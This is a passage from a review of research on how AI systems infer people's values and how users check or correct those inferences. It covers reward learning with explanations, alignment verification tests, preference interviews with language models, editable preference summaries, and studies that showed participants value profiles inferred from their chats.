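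If the dogs contributed almost nothing, the tester fails the explanation. The car then draws another reward function from those it still considers possible and explains that one. The tester chooses the better of the two explanations or, in simple cases, can supply the correct one instead. The car rules out reward functions that conflict with the feedback, adopts the most probable of the rest, and retakes the tests until it passes them all.

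The car behaves correctly in front of the woman with two dogs, and only its explanation shows the tester that it would go wrong elsewhere. The tester doesn't have to think of trying a stray dog. More recordings would not have revealed the problem. When Mahmud and colleagues increased the number of ranked pairs from 2 to 2,048, the accuracy of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning stopped improving at 128 pairs when the rewards were simple weighted sums and at 1,024 when they were more complicated.

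Each choice between two explanations should rule out half of the remaining reward functions on average, if the reward is a weighted sum and the explanations are random. The number of choices needed to rule out x per cent is then

k = log₂(1 ÷ (1 − x/100))

so seven choices would rule out just over 99%. Real explanations are not random, and the experiments used 64 choices for weighted sums and 256 for more complicated rewards.

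One type of explanation gives each feature's contribution with a plus or minus sign, so the tester can see whether dogs count for or against driving on. A saliency map gives only the size of each contribution, so for a reward function with four features, up to 16 combinations of signs would produce the same map.

The table gives the average reward each method earned in new environments, where higher is better. The explanation methods used the tester's choices between pairs.

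| Domain | What the training data left unclear | No explanations | With signs | Without signs | True reward known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | whether water is bad, or the place where it lay | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | whether to stop for a dog alone | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | whether lava is bad, since none appeared | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
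| Route planning | whether accidents or good phone coverage matter, since they went together | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | whether colour matters, since coins and enemies had fixed colours | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Explanations with signs came close to the best possible result in four of the five domains. The average for CoinRush includes some bad runs, the worst of which earned 17.7. In DogWalk, explanations without signs did much worse than no explanations at all, probably because the feedback led the car to give dogs a large weight but let it choose the wrong sign.

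Mahmud and colleagues reported no human participants. They simulated the tester, averaged each result over 60 runs with different random seeds, and assumed correct feedback. The DogWalk result is more worrying than a false acceptance, because the tester made no mistake when it approved the true but incomplete statement that dogs matter. A travel program could get similar approval by asking a traveller whether the time of her flight matters to her. She would truthfully say yes, and the program might then book her on flights that land at midnight when she wanted to leave at dawn.

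### Scouts and their commander

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022) put real people in the tester's role in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*. Each of 135 participants commanded three robot scouts looking for a safe path across an unknown map of 20 by 20 squares. The scouts could also save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore the map and collect resources. The game assigned each participant a percentage for the importance of each of these four goals. The percentages appeared on her screen, but the scouts couldn't see them.

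In each round, every scout proposed a route, and the participant accepted or rejected each proposal. The scouts inferred the percentages from her answers. They assumed that she would tend to accept routes that suited her goals and that she would choose the answers most likely to teach them something.

Yuan and colleagues divided the participants into three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposed routes. Another also saw a sentence on each route's benefit, for instance that it was among the best for saving time. The full-explanation group also learned what the scout was giving up, such as wanting "to save more time at the cost of map exploration", and how its estimate of the goals was changing.

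The researchers scored the scouts by how closely their ranking of the four goals matched the true one. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The scouts scored about 0.2 with proposals alone, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. Leaving ties aside, this means they ordered about 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs of goals correctly. All the scouts used the same learning method, so the explanations must have helped by leading people to give more useful answers.

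The difference between 0.4 and 0.5 was not significant. Yet participants with full explanations were clearly better at estimating what the scouts believed, while those who saw only proposals did not improve at this during the game. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people may have been too busy with the rest of the game to use the extra detail. Another possible reason is that accepting or rejecting three routes allows only eight combinations, which may have been too few to convey that detail. A participant who saw that the scouts overrated speed could tell them only by rejecting a route. The game did ask participants to estimate the scouts' percentages, but the scouts never used those answers.

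Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, although the scouts in one group understood their commanders much less well than those in the others. One reason may be that the scouts always reached their destination in the end. In this experiment, users' trust was therefore a poor measure of how well the system understood them.

### Whether a correction helped

The commander's answers improved the scouts' estimates on average, but a correction can also make a robot worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied whether people notice when this happens. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a board with patches of lava. They knew the scoring rule: 4 points for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, minus 2 for a red one, minus 3 for lava and minus 0.1 for every step. In each of five rounds, they marked the moves they would have made differently,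 and the software searched six ready-made agents for the one that agreed best with their corrections. Because there were only six, even good corrections could lead to a worse agent.

One group received only a notice that the agent had changed. The other groups watched the old and new agents side by side and decided which to keep. They saw the agents on the board where they had given their corrections, a random board, or the board where the agents' scores differed most.

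The researchers told participants that an update might make the agent worse, but people still tended to assume that their feedback had helped. This resembles false acceptance, except that participants were approving the result of their own correction. Participants who saw the board with the largest difference were significantly better at judging updates, especially harmful ones.

This suggests that when the traveller corrects an inferred value, the program should show her a trip that it would now book differently. But Solomon and colleagues chose the most revealing board by using the true scoring rule, which a travel program doesn't have. The program could instead look for the trip on which its old and new inferences disagree most, without knowing which is right. None of the four groups tested this method.

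### A driving test for values

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) ask how few questions a person needs to check a robot that has already finished learning. They compare this check to a driving test, which can be short and the same for every candidate. They define a robot as aligned with a person if any behavior that is best under the robot's reward function is also best under the person's.

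Suppose the traveller would pay an extra £20 for more legroom but not an extra £60. The program scores flights by subtracting the price and adding L pounds for legroom. She asks it to choose between an £80 flight with legroom and a £60 flight without. If it picks the £80 flight, L must be more than 20. She then raises the price of the flight with legroom to £120. If the program now picks the £60 flight, L must be less than 60. Any program that makes both choices has a value of L in the range she can accept, however it arrived at that value.

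Brown and colleagues build such tests for robots with many features. Each question sets a limit on the robot's weights, and the method drops questions whose limits follow from the others. On a small island map, two questions were enough to prove that a robot was aligned. Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially built environments are enough to verify approximate alignment across infinitely many others, if the tester can see everything the robot would do in both. In a driving simulation, they built tests from a simulated person's answers, and one test of six questions classified reward functions as aligned or misaligned with perfect accuracy.

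The proof that short tests can establish exact alignment assumes that the robot consistently pursues some reward function, and that this function is a weighted sum of features the person also uses. The traveller who takes dawn flights, for example, wants a full day with her mother. If her test covers only price and legroom, a program can pass it and still book her to arrive in the evening.

Brown and colleagues call shared features their biggest assumption and defend it in several ways. Features can be as complicated as necessary, including ones that a neural network has learned. Newer robots can detect when their features fail to explain what a person does, and ask the person about the missing one. An imperfect set of features may still give a useful approximate test. The second defence is the most relevant to the traveller, but it works only if the program's features fail to explain her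 behaviour. Price already seems to explain her dawn flights, because they are cheap.

### Assigned goals and personal values

The main strength of these experiments is that the researchers wrote the reward function in advance, so they could tell whether a person had correctly confirmed what the system learned or had accepted a mistake. Solomon and colleagues could count it as a mistake when someone kept a worse agent, and Yuan and colleagues could measure how far the scouts' estimates were from their commander's values.

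The main weakness is that task goals are much simpler than personal values. Yuan's participants could see four percentages, already in the scouts' terms. The traveller has no such list, and she may never have compared independence with security. If people who know the scoring rule tend to assume that an update has helped, people judging a statement about their own values will probably miss more errors. They may also read the statement more carefully, since they have to live with the result, but these experiments can't show how much that helps.

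A few studies have moved towards people's own judgements. *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments* describes a tool for directing search-and-rescue aircraft. Operators can draw areas of interest, and the software estimates how much they value different locations, allowing for errors in what they enter. An evaluation with expert users tested how well the estimate matched the operator's own mental picture. This is still a task goal that an operator can point to on a map.

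Brown and colleagues also ran a small pilot of their driving test using their own preferences. The best accuracy was 72%, compared with 100% for the best tests built from simulated answers. Guessing would have scored about 50%, because they had aimed for a roughly even mix of aligned and misaligned reward functions. They counted a reward function as truly aligned if the driving it produced seemed reasonable to them. They call this procedure "unjustified", since a reward function can produce one sensible drive and still go wrong in situations that the drive never reaches.

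## Experiments with language models that draw out a user's values in dialogue

Most participants in the robot experiments followed a scoring rule that researchers had written. A language model can instead ask people about their own standards and let them answer in their own words. Since there is no list of a person's true values to compare the results with, researchers usually have the model predict the person's judgements of new cases and count how many predictions match. A high score means the model has learned something about the person, but it doesn't show whether she has seen or checked the model's conclusions.

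### Interviewing the user

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes generative active task elicitation (GATE), a method in which GPT-4 interviewed people for five minutes. Each of the 388 participants dealt with one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what counts as a valid email address. GPT-4 asked some participants yes-or-no questions, asked others open-ended questions, and gave others invented borderline cases to judge. Comparison groups wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, for articles only, labelled existing examples. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 estimated how likely each person was to say yes to each one.

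The interviews improved GPT-4's predictions in all three subjects, although for email addresses the improvement was significant only in borderline cases. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the written paragraph in all three subjects, but the study was too small to establish this for the bread question. Participants found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding.

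For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. People can thus be sincerely wrong about their own standards, and a user who confirms an inferred value could make the same mistake.

Li and colleagues also looked for signs that the interviews had changed people's minds. They compared how often interviewed participants and paragraph writers said yes to each test question and saw no shift. This comparison would detect a general push in one direction, but not individual changes that cancelled out.

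GATE's results cover only prediction, because participants never saw GPT-4's conclusions about them. In a separate test, Li and colleagues replaced the participants with GPT-4 playing invented people. GPT-4 imitated human answers well for articles and email addresses but not for the bread question, the closest of the three to a question about values.

### A dialogue that states its hypothesis

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA), a system that tells the user what it has inferred. For example, a user might want a software agent to be "respectful" while it gathers apples on a board of 36 squares that it shares with three other agents. Each of the four owns one orchard.

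IRDA first groups recordings of the agent's behaviour by similarity and picks the most typical recording from each group, so the user sees varied behaviour. The user then says whether the agent was respectful in each recording and explains why in one to three sentences.

A language model then states what her judgements seem to depend on. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier and longer version of the paper, gives the example of whether the agent stays in its own orchard. The model also suggests features she may not have considered, such as whether the agent picks up garbage or steals apples. She says whether the hypothesis is correct and whether the other features matter. If her view has changed, she can go back and explain the first recordings again.

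Next, the model classifies a new set of recordings and asks her about the one it is least sure of:

uncertainty = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

The uncertainty is 0.9 if the two probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, and 0.02 if they are 0.99 and 0.01. The full design repeats this step until the uncertainty of every recording falls below a set level, but the studies allowed only one round to save time.

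Finally, a language model acts as the reward function. It reads the whole conversation and a text map of the agent's moves, and gives a reward of 1 if "respectful" is the more probable label and 0 otherwise. The conversation serves as the description of the user's values, so she has no final summary to approve.

Blair and colleagues ran two studies at the University of Waterloo. In the first, 21 people taught the system what they meant by respect. In the second, nine people considered dilemmas from the Moral Machine, in which a self-driving car must stay on course or swerve, and either choice may kill someone. Each participant then labelled 50 cases, and the researchers used 20 of them to test the predictions. The 2025 paper says the system ran on GPT-3.5, while the 2024 version says GPT-4 Turbo was used to state the hypotheses.

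The main baseline was a language model that used participants' explanations without the reflective dialogue. The researchers also trained small neural networks on 30 labels per person.

| Method | Respect (21 people) | Moral dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
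| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The respect figures are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%. The dialogue beat the main baseline by 9 percentage points for respect, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 13. It beat the baseline by 12 points for the dilemmas, but with only nine participants the interval was 4 to 27.

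The dialogue was not the best method for the dilemmas. The networks in the table received each dilemma as a ready-made list of 26 numbers, which made their task easier. But even networks that worked from pictures scored 67% when trained on one person's labels and 77% when trained on everyone's. Participants also agreed more about the dilemmas than about respect, which made pooling their labels useful.

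Labelling was also quicker. The dialogue about the dilemmas took 18 minutes on average, while labelling 50 of them took 12. At that pace, 30 labels would have produced a more accurate model in about seven minutes, less than half the time of the dialogue. For respect, 30 labels would have taken about eight minutes and the dialogue took 16, but the dialogue was more accurate.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement over the main baseline came from understanding people better. According to the 2024 version, participants used only the full system, and the baseline model received only the conversation before the reflection, so it had less text to work from. Participants also labelled the test cases after the reflection, and several said in interviews that the model's suggestions had changed what they meant by respect. Even a model that captured their first explanations perfectly would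 have mispredicted some of their later labels. Some of the nine points may therefore come from participants adopting the system's ideas, a possibility that experiments with false descriptions test more directly.

Seven of the 21 participants in the first study and one of the nine in the second went back to revise their explanations. Blair and colleagues don't report how many told the model that its hypothesis was wrong, so we don't know how often participants accepted a wrong hypothesis. They also didn't train an agent on the resulting rewards.

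The first study suggests that a useful check should state the specific features a user judges a value by. Participants used 12 different features between them to judge respect, and only two people used the same set. One person cared only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each. Most would probably have said yes to "Do you value respect?", but the system would have learned very little from that answer about how the agent should behave.

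### When choices and reasons disagree

A person's choices can suggest different values from her explanations of them. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) studies such conflicts in a 2020 consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Each of 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them explained at least one choice in writing, giving 3,229 explanations in total. Annotators had already labeled the values mentioned in these explanations, and the researchers used the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

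The method starts with a list of the values relevant to each policy. A value is relevant to a policy if at least 20 explanations across all participants connected the two. For each person, the software scores a value by adding up the points that the person gave to the policies it is relevant to.

Suppose a resident gives 60 points to having the municipality take the lead and 40 to large-scale generation in a few places. All five values are relevant to the first policy, but only cost-effectiveness and nature are relevant to the second. She explains the first choice by writing that somebody has to take charge, and doesn't explain the second.

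| Value | Score from choices | Score after using her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 40 |
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 40 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 60 | 60 |

Her choices rank cost-effectiveness and nature above leadership, but leadership is the only value she mentioned. The software flags this as a conflict and gives priority to her stated reason. It treats cost-effectiveness and nature as irrelevant to her first choice, subtracts those 60 points from each, and breaks the remaining tie in favour of leadership. As a side effect, cooperation and self-determination rank above cost-effectiveness, although she mentioned none of the three.

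Liscio and colleagues give priority to reasons based on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that "valuing is deliberatively consequential". On this view, someone who values privacy will treat an action's effect on her privacy as a reason for or against it when she decides what to do. They infer that if she chose by weighing her values, those values should appear in her explanation of the choice.

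The inference depends on that condition. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that people make moral choices by intuition, not deliberation. Liscio and colleagues set his argument aside because they want to support public deliberation, not model how individuals make moral decisions. But a resident who chose by intuition may afterwards write whatever reason sounds best. Another may care a lot about cost but not mention it because it seems obvious.

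To test the method, two evaluators read participants' choices and the reasons they gave, then judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, the method that combined choices and reasons matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as the method that used choices alone. Using reasons alone worked almost as well as combining them with choices.

However, the choices-only method was easy to beat. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six policies, so this method ranked it first, or tied for first, for every participant. The evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons that they both judged. They had also read the explanations that the competing method relied on. The test measured only agreement with these outside readers. Nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right or checked whether the rankings predicted their later judgements.

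Liscio and colleagues also proposed a way to decide which participants to ask about conflicts between their choices and their reasons. Either the software has misread a participant's explanation, and she can correct the mistake, or her choices and reasons really differ, and she may want to reconsider one of them. For each person, the software measures the distance between the ranking of values from her choices and the ranking from her reasons. A pair of values in opposite order adds 2 to the distance, and a pair tied in only one ranking adds 1. The software first asks the people with the largest distances whether it has read their explanations correctly, then uses their answers to improve how it reads everyone else's.

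The researchers simulated this process by looking up the stored annotations instead of contacting anyone. Choosing people by distance worked no better than choosing them at random, and it tended to select people who had written little. Someone whose explanations mention none of the five values has a ranking consisting only of ties, which is at a distance of 10 from any ranking without ties. She therefore appears to have a severe conflict, even though the system can learn almost nothing from her explanations.

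### Summaries that users can edit

Later systems condense a person's behaviour into a short text that she could, in principle, read and correct. *PRISM-X* (2026) prompts GPT-4o to combine a user's demographic data, past conversations and self-description into a prose profile. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) uses a summary that a model revises as the user makes new choices. Another prompt has a model predict from a summary which of two responses the user will prefer. This tests prediction and works without showing the user the summary.

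Some of these formats would make inferences easier to check. In *DRACULA* (2026), a model infers rules from the actions that a user selected or rejected for a research assistant, and it must cite specific examples as evidence for each rule. *PersonalAlign* (2026) prompts a model to summarize long-term app use and to give a brief reason and a high, medium or low confidence rating for each preference.

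*DoubleAgents* (2025) is more cautious. It has a model describe how the user edited a plan, for instance by removing two people from a list of those to contact, and instructs it, "Do not infer motives." A user can easily verify such a record, but it gives the system little guidance in a different situation. If a travel program recorded only that a traveller had replaced a dawn flight with a midday one, it would have no basis for choosing between an early train and a later one.

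In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) counted what users did with an editable summary in a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. Users name something they want to see more of or avoid, and GPT-5.2 expands it into a bulleted list. While they watch, Compass prompts them about videos that might match and suggests new preferences based on their behaviour. Fifteen people, nearly all aged 18 to 24, took part in up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Eight used Compass, and seven used a version that left them to open a settings page themselves.

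The Compass group changed their existing preferences 92 times, and the other group did so once. In 76 of the 92 cases, the user marked a video as a good or bad example, and the software rewrote the bullet points. Users edited the text directly ten times. They may therefore not have read the summary when they made most of their corrections.

Compass users also saw 506 notifications that they could answer:

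| Notification | Confirmed | Rejected | Swiped past | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident that a video matches a preference | 23 | 7 | 284 | 21 |
| Unsure whether a video matches | 19 | 16 | 67 | 2 |
| Suggests a new preference | 18 | not offered | 15 | 34 |

Users gave a usable answer to 34% of the notifications about uncertain matches but only 9% of those about confident ones. Of the 83 answers that confirmed or rejected something, 60 (72%) were confirmations, but those 60 make up only 12% of all notifications. A system that proceeds unless the user objects would have counted the 423 unanswered notifications as agreement.

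The share of notifications that users rejected fell by 3.2 percentage points per session, which Barua and colleagues take as a sign that the notifications were getting more accurate. But the share that users confirmed did not rise significantly, so users may just have paid less attention. Experiments on how often to ask could test this.

After the study, participants made 408 judgements of whether videos from their feeds matched preferences they had written. The researchers compared ways of predicting these judgements using the F1 score, which measures how well a method finds true matches and avoids false ones. The name of a preference alone predicted the judgements better (0.76) than the expanded bullet points did (0.68), and it still did when two example videos were added to each (0.79 and 0.73). The test somewhat favoured the name, because participants saw only the name when judging. Barua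 and colleagues kept the bullet points because users can inspect and edit them.

Compass changed what people watched. Videos matching a "see more" preference made up 49% of the Compass group's feeds and 20% of the other group's, as measured by software that compared videos with the users' own lists. But those lists mostly named topics, such as football or stand-up comedy, so the study offers little evidence about whether people would correct a statement of their values.

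### Learning from corrections

Users often correct an assistant without saying what they want instead. *LiveAsset* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 331 messages in which people corrected or clarified the work of coding assistants. In 135 of them, the person pointed out a problem without stating a requirement. LiveAsset therefore compares the work before and after each correction to infer what the user wanted and why.

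In one LiveAsset example, a user is reviewing a hair styler and asks how it helps on busy mornings. The assistant adds that drying and styling at once saves a step. The user keeps that point but objects to an invented claim about saving ten minutes. LiveAsset stores an explanation (personal claims in a review should reflect actual experience), requirements that software can test, and facts, such as that the user has not timed the styler. It links each fact to the user's message.

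When a similar request arrives, LiveAsset gives the assistant the relevant entries. Before the assistant delivers a draft, a model labels each requirement as met, unmet or not applicable. The assistant revises the draft until no requirement is unmet or a revision fails to increase the number met.

Liu and colleagues tested this with GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash on five sets of tasks. Simulated users supplied all the corrections that LiveAsset learned from. On π-Bench, a set of research and reporting tasks, the assistant repeated tasks it had been corrected on. With GPT-6 Luna, it met 93% of the requirements revealed in those conversations when it used LiveAsset, 80% when it only reread the conversations, and 22% when it had no record of them.

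LiveAsset's advantage over rereading was less reliable when the tasks changed. On PAST-Bench, which covers office work such as sharing notes and answering helpdesk requests, LiveAsset scored higher than rereading with GPT-6 Luna (0.956 versus 0.933) but lower with DeepSeek (0.866 versus 0.957).

On π-Bench, GPT-6 Luna's result fell from 93% to 79% when the researchers removed the inferred explanations but kept the requirements and facts. It fell only to 88% when they turned off the review of drafts instead. In a closer analysis of 20 tasks, 4 of 40 final results with GPT-6 Luna and 6 of 38 with DeepSeek passed the review but broke a requirement. The review had never flagged most of the requirements that remained unmet.

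The simulated users gave unusually good feedback. The program that played them had access to the scoring criteria, tracked which requirements were unmet, and continued until it judged them met or the conversation reached its limit. A real user may give up after one correction, or correct something for a reason that applies only that day.

LiveAsset does not have users read the stored explanation, so these results measure later performance, not how well users can check the explanation. Suppose the traveller replaces an overnight connection with a direct flight because she has a meeting the next morning, and the program concludes that she always puts comfort before price. Reviewing later bookings against that conclusion would enforce the mistake, because the review never checks the conclusion against what she wants.

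## Studies of people shown the values inferred from their chats

In two studies from 2026, researchers inferred a profile of each participant's values from everyday chats, showed participants their profiles and the reasoning behind them, and asked what they thought. Participants had already described their own values, so the researchers could compare each profile with a self-description it had not influenced. Both samples were small and young, with 20 people (average age 23) in one study and 18 (median age 19.5) in the other.

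### A month of chats with Day

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people text a chatbot called Day for about a month. Day ran on Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions to behave like a close friend who eats and sleeps, and never to identify itself as an AI, although participants knew it was one. On average, each participant sent 159 messages over 24 days.

Day's basic instructions didn't mention values, because Yun and colleagues wanted them to emerge from ordinary talk about dinner plans and dull jobs. But before each session, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the person's earlier messages and wrote a plan for Day. One of the two planning prompts included a question about the person's "core motivations, fears, values", so the chats may have revealed more about values than small talk usually does.

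After each person had filled in the 57-item Schwartz questionnaire, Gemini 2.5 Pro read their chats and answered the same questionnaire as if it were them. For each item, it gave a score from 1 to 6, a reply in the person's voice, a confidence level and evidence from their messages.

Averaged over the 19 values, the model's scores matched the participants' exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For comparison, rolling a die for each answer would match exactly 17% of the time and come within one point at most half the time.

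A guesser could do better than the die by giving high scores to whatever most people endorse. To see whether the model could tell participants apart, Yun and colleagues also calculated a weighted kappa for each value:

kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the two scores) ÷ (average squared gap expected by chance)

The chance figure is what one would expect if the model's scores were shuffled among the participants. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the model did no better than chance.

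| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Power over resources | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| Societal security | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Self-direction in thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

The model came within one point on self-direction in thought about 75% of the time, but its kappa was almost zero. Probably nearly everyone claimed to form their own views and the model gave nearly everyone a high score, so the scores didn't distinguish who cared more. For humility, fewer scores were close, but they separated people better. The average kappa over all 19 values was about 0.25.

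The rank correlation has a similar weakness. Most people value caring for those close to them more than dominating others, so a typical person's profile would also correlate with each participant's answers. Yun and colleagues don't report how strong that correlation would be.

Participants then compared radar charts of their values without knowing where each chart came from. Fifteen of the 20 chose the chart based on their own questionnaire over the one based on the model's answers. If the two charts had been equally convincing, 15 or more people would have chosen the questionnaire chart about 2% of the time.

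The five who preferred the model's chart gave some good reasons. One had misread several survey questions that the model had interpreted correctly. Another said that Koreans tend to pick answers in the middle, and that she would be more opinionated if she took the survey again. The questionnaire is therefore an imperfect measure of people's values, which may explain some of the disagreements.

### How far generic text passes

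In another blind test, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered five questions on each participant's behalf. Everyone got a question about the responsibilities of the wealthy and one about community versus individual freedom. The other three were questions the participant would ask a potential friend, such as "What does love mean to you?"

The model wrote four answers to each question. It based them on her chats, her questionnaire scores, a random set of values, and the opposite of what it took her views to be. She rated how much each answer sounded like her, from 1 to 6, and the researchers converted the average rating to a percentage:

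alignment = (average rating − 1) ÷ 5 × 100

| Basis of the answers | All questions | Her own questions |
|---|---|---|
| Her chats | 77% | 77% |
| Her questionnaire scores | 73% | 72% |
| Random values | 51% | 54% |
| Opposite of her views | 35% | 25% |

The 51% for random answers corresponds to an average rating of about 3.5, the middle of the scale, and doesn't mean that participants accepted half of them. Some participants gave these answers middling ratings because the answers were pleasant and general enough to suit anybody. A system that shows people vague statements about their values is therefore likely to get plenty of lukewarm agreement, even if it has no information about them.

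A month of chats added 26 points over that baseline, and 19 questionnaire scores added 22. Some of the 4-point difference may come from tone, since the ratings combined an answer's content with its style. Several participants recognized their own phrasing in the chat-based answers, and one noticed that the model had copied his habit of opening with filler words.

Participants usually spotted the opposite answers easily. But two people rated both an answer and its supposed opposite highly, because they agreed with something in each. Accepting one value doesn't always mean rejecting the value a designer chose as its opposite.

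### Reading the model's reasons

After the blind comparison, participants could open the model's reasoning for each item. These were some of the largest disagreements:

| What the item asked about | Own score | Model's score | Basis for the model's score | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A secure and stable country | 5 | 2 | The subject never came up | Accepted the 2 |
| Being wealthy | 5 | 2 | He had eaten a cheap, good kebab | Rejected it as "super forced" |
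| Power to make people do what he wants | 2 | 5 | He enjoyed "psychoanalysing" the chatbot | Rejected it as overstated |
| Never being shamed | 3 | 6 | She had said she felt embarrassed to exist | Said she didn't care what others thought |
| Caring for nature | 6 | 2 | It drew no connection from his meditation | Thought it had missed something obvious |

In the case about national security, the model wrote in the participant's voice that the subject was "not really something I think about". He read this and said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." In the blind comparison, he had chosen his own chart over the model's.

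The man who had eaten the kebab rejected the inference, and because the model cited the kebab, he could see how flimsy the evidence was. If the screen had shown only "wealth: 2 out of 6", he could still have disagreed, but he wouldn't have known that. The reasoning also made it possible to see that the model had confused enjoying people's reactions with wanting control over them, and feeling ashamed in private with worrying about one's public image.

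Indirect evidence sometimes worked well. Another participant had also given national security a 5, and the model gave him the same score although he had never discussed the subject. It inferred the score from his strategy games, his reading about AI risk and his plans for law school. He was impressed that it had chosen a 5 and not a 6, which he took as a sign that it had distinguished his concern from "mindless flag-waving".

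### Inference from silence

The national security score came from what Yun and colleagues call inference from silence, in which the model treated a topic's absence from the chats as a sign that the person didn't value it. The prompt required a score from 1 to 6 for every item and had no option for saying that the chats contained no evidence.

Silence can be evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the person would have been to raise the subject if she cared about it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half of all people value national security highly. Over a month of casual chats, 10% of those people would mention it, as would 2% of everyone else. If a participant never mentions it, the probability that she values it highly is

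(0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.48

so the silence has lowered it by only 2 percentage points. For a subject that 80% of those who cared would have raised, such as their children, the same silence would lower the probability to 17%. A model that gives an unmentioned value a low score treats every subject like the second one.

In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) report the same problem from building a system that infers values from people's messages to one another. Their model, Gemma 3 27B, could rate a value from 1 to 5 or answer −1 for "no data". A 1 was supposed to mean that the person had rejected the value. In early tests on the researchers' own chats, 38% of Gemma's ratings were 1s, compared with 3.4% of GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 had found no data in more than two-thirds of the cases that Gemma rated 1.

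Koo and colleagues rewrote the prompt to say that a 1 required concrete evidence of rejection. Gemma's 1s fell from 767 to 359 across the same 245 conversations but still made up 20% of its ratings. Some of the remaining 1s were defensible, since Gemma drew conclusions from weaker evidence than GPT-5.2 did.

Some values come up much more often than others. In the finished study, Gemma found enough evidence to rate self-direction, stimulation and conformity in over 94% of conversations, but tradition in only 18%. A travel program likewise has a great deal of evidence about price and almost none about most other things. It would do better to tell the traveller that her bookings contain no evidence about comfort than to give comfort a low score.

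### A separate profile for each relationship

For *Value Faces* (September 2026), 18 people supplied 79 chat logs from iMessage, WhatsApp, Discord and Slack. Each log contained a participant's conversations with one person or group. The system built a profile of the ten original Schwartz values for each log.

Koo and colleagues give the example of a woman who argues for her own judgement with a colleague but defers to her mother on the same question. A single profile would average the two responses and describe neither relationship well. They call the values a person expresses in a particular relationship "demonstrated values", and they don't treat any of her profiles as the authentic one. This is compatible with Schwartz's view that values hold across situations, because a person can hold a value everywhere and show it only where it is relevant.

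One participant had led one group project and been an ordinary member of another. He showed more power and less benevolence in the chats of the group he led than in those of the other group, which he attributed to the demands of each role. If an assistant had read only the chats from the project he led and told him that he valued power, he might reasonably have both agreed and disagreed.

The system splits each log into conversations wherever two hours pass without a message. Gemma rates each value in each conversation, scores how much the conversation reveals about the person's values (insight), and scores how clearly it shows each value (confidence). Insight and confidence both run from 0 to 100. They determine how much a rating counts:

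weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × insight ÷ 100) × (confidence ÷ 100)

profile score = Σ (weight × rating) ÷ Σ weight

The part in the first brackets runs from 0.2 to 1, so at equal confidence the most revealing conversation counts five times as much as the least revealing one. The score for a value excludes conversations with no data on that value. Suppose one long conversation gets a 5 for achievement, with an insight of 80 and a confidence of 90, and a brief exchange gets a 2, with an insight of 10 and a confidence of 30. The weights are 0.756 and 0.084, so the profile score is 4.7, whereas a plain average would be 3.5.

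This keeps a hundred messages about what time to meet from outweighing one serious talk. It does not protect against a confident misreading, because the same model supplies both the rating and the weights. Koo and colleagues also chose 0.8 partly because pilot users found the resulting profiles closer to their own understanding of their relationships. That makes the profiles easier to recognize, but not necessarily more accurate.

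To test whether the profiles differed between relationships, the researchers set aside some conversations and had a program guess from the value ratings alone which log each one came from. It was right 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% for random guessing. The difference is real but modest, and some of it reflects subject matter. One participant's chats with a group of speedrunners, who try to finish video games as fast as possible, scored high on achievement because the group talked about speed.

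### Agreement recorded in advance

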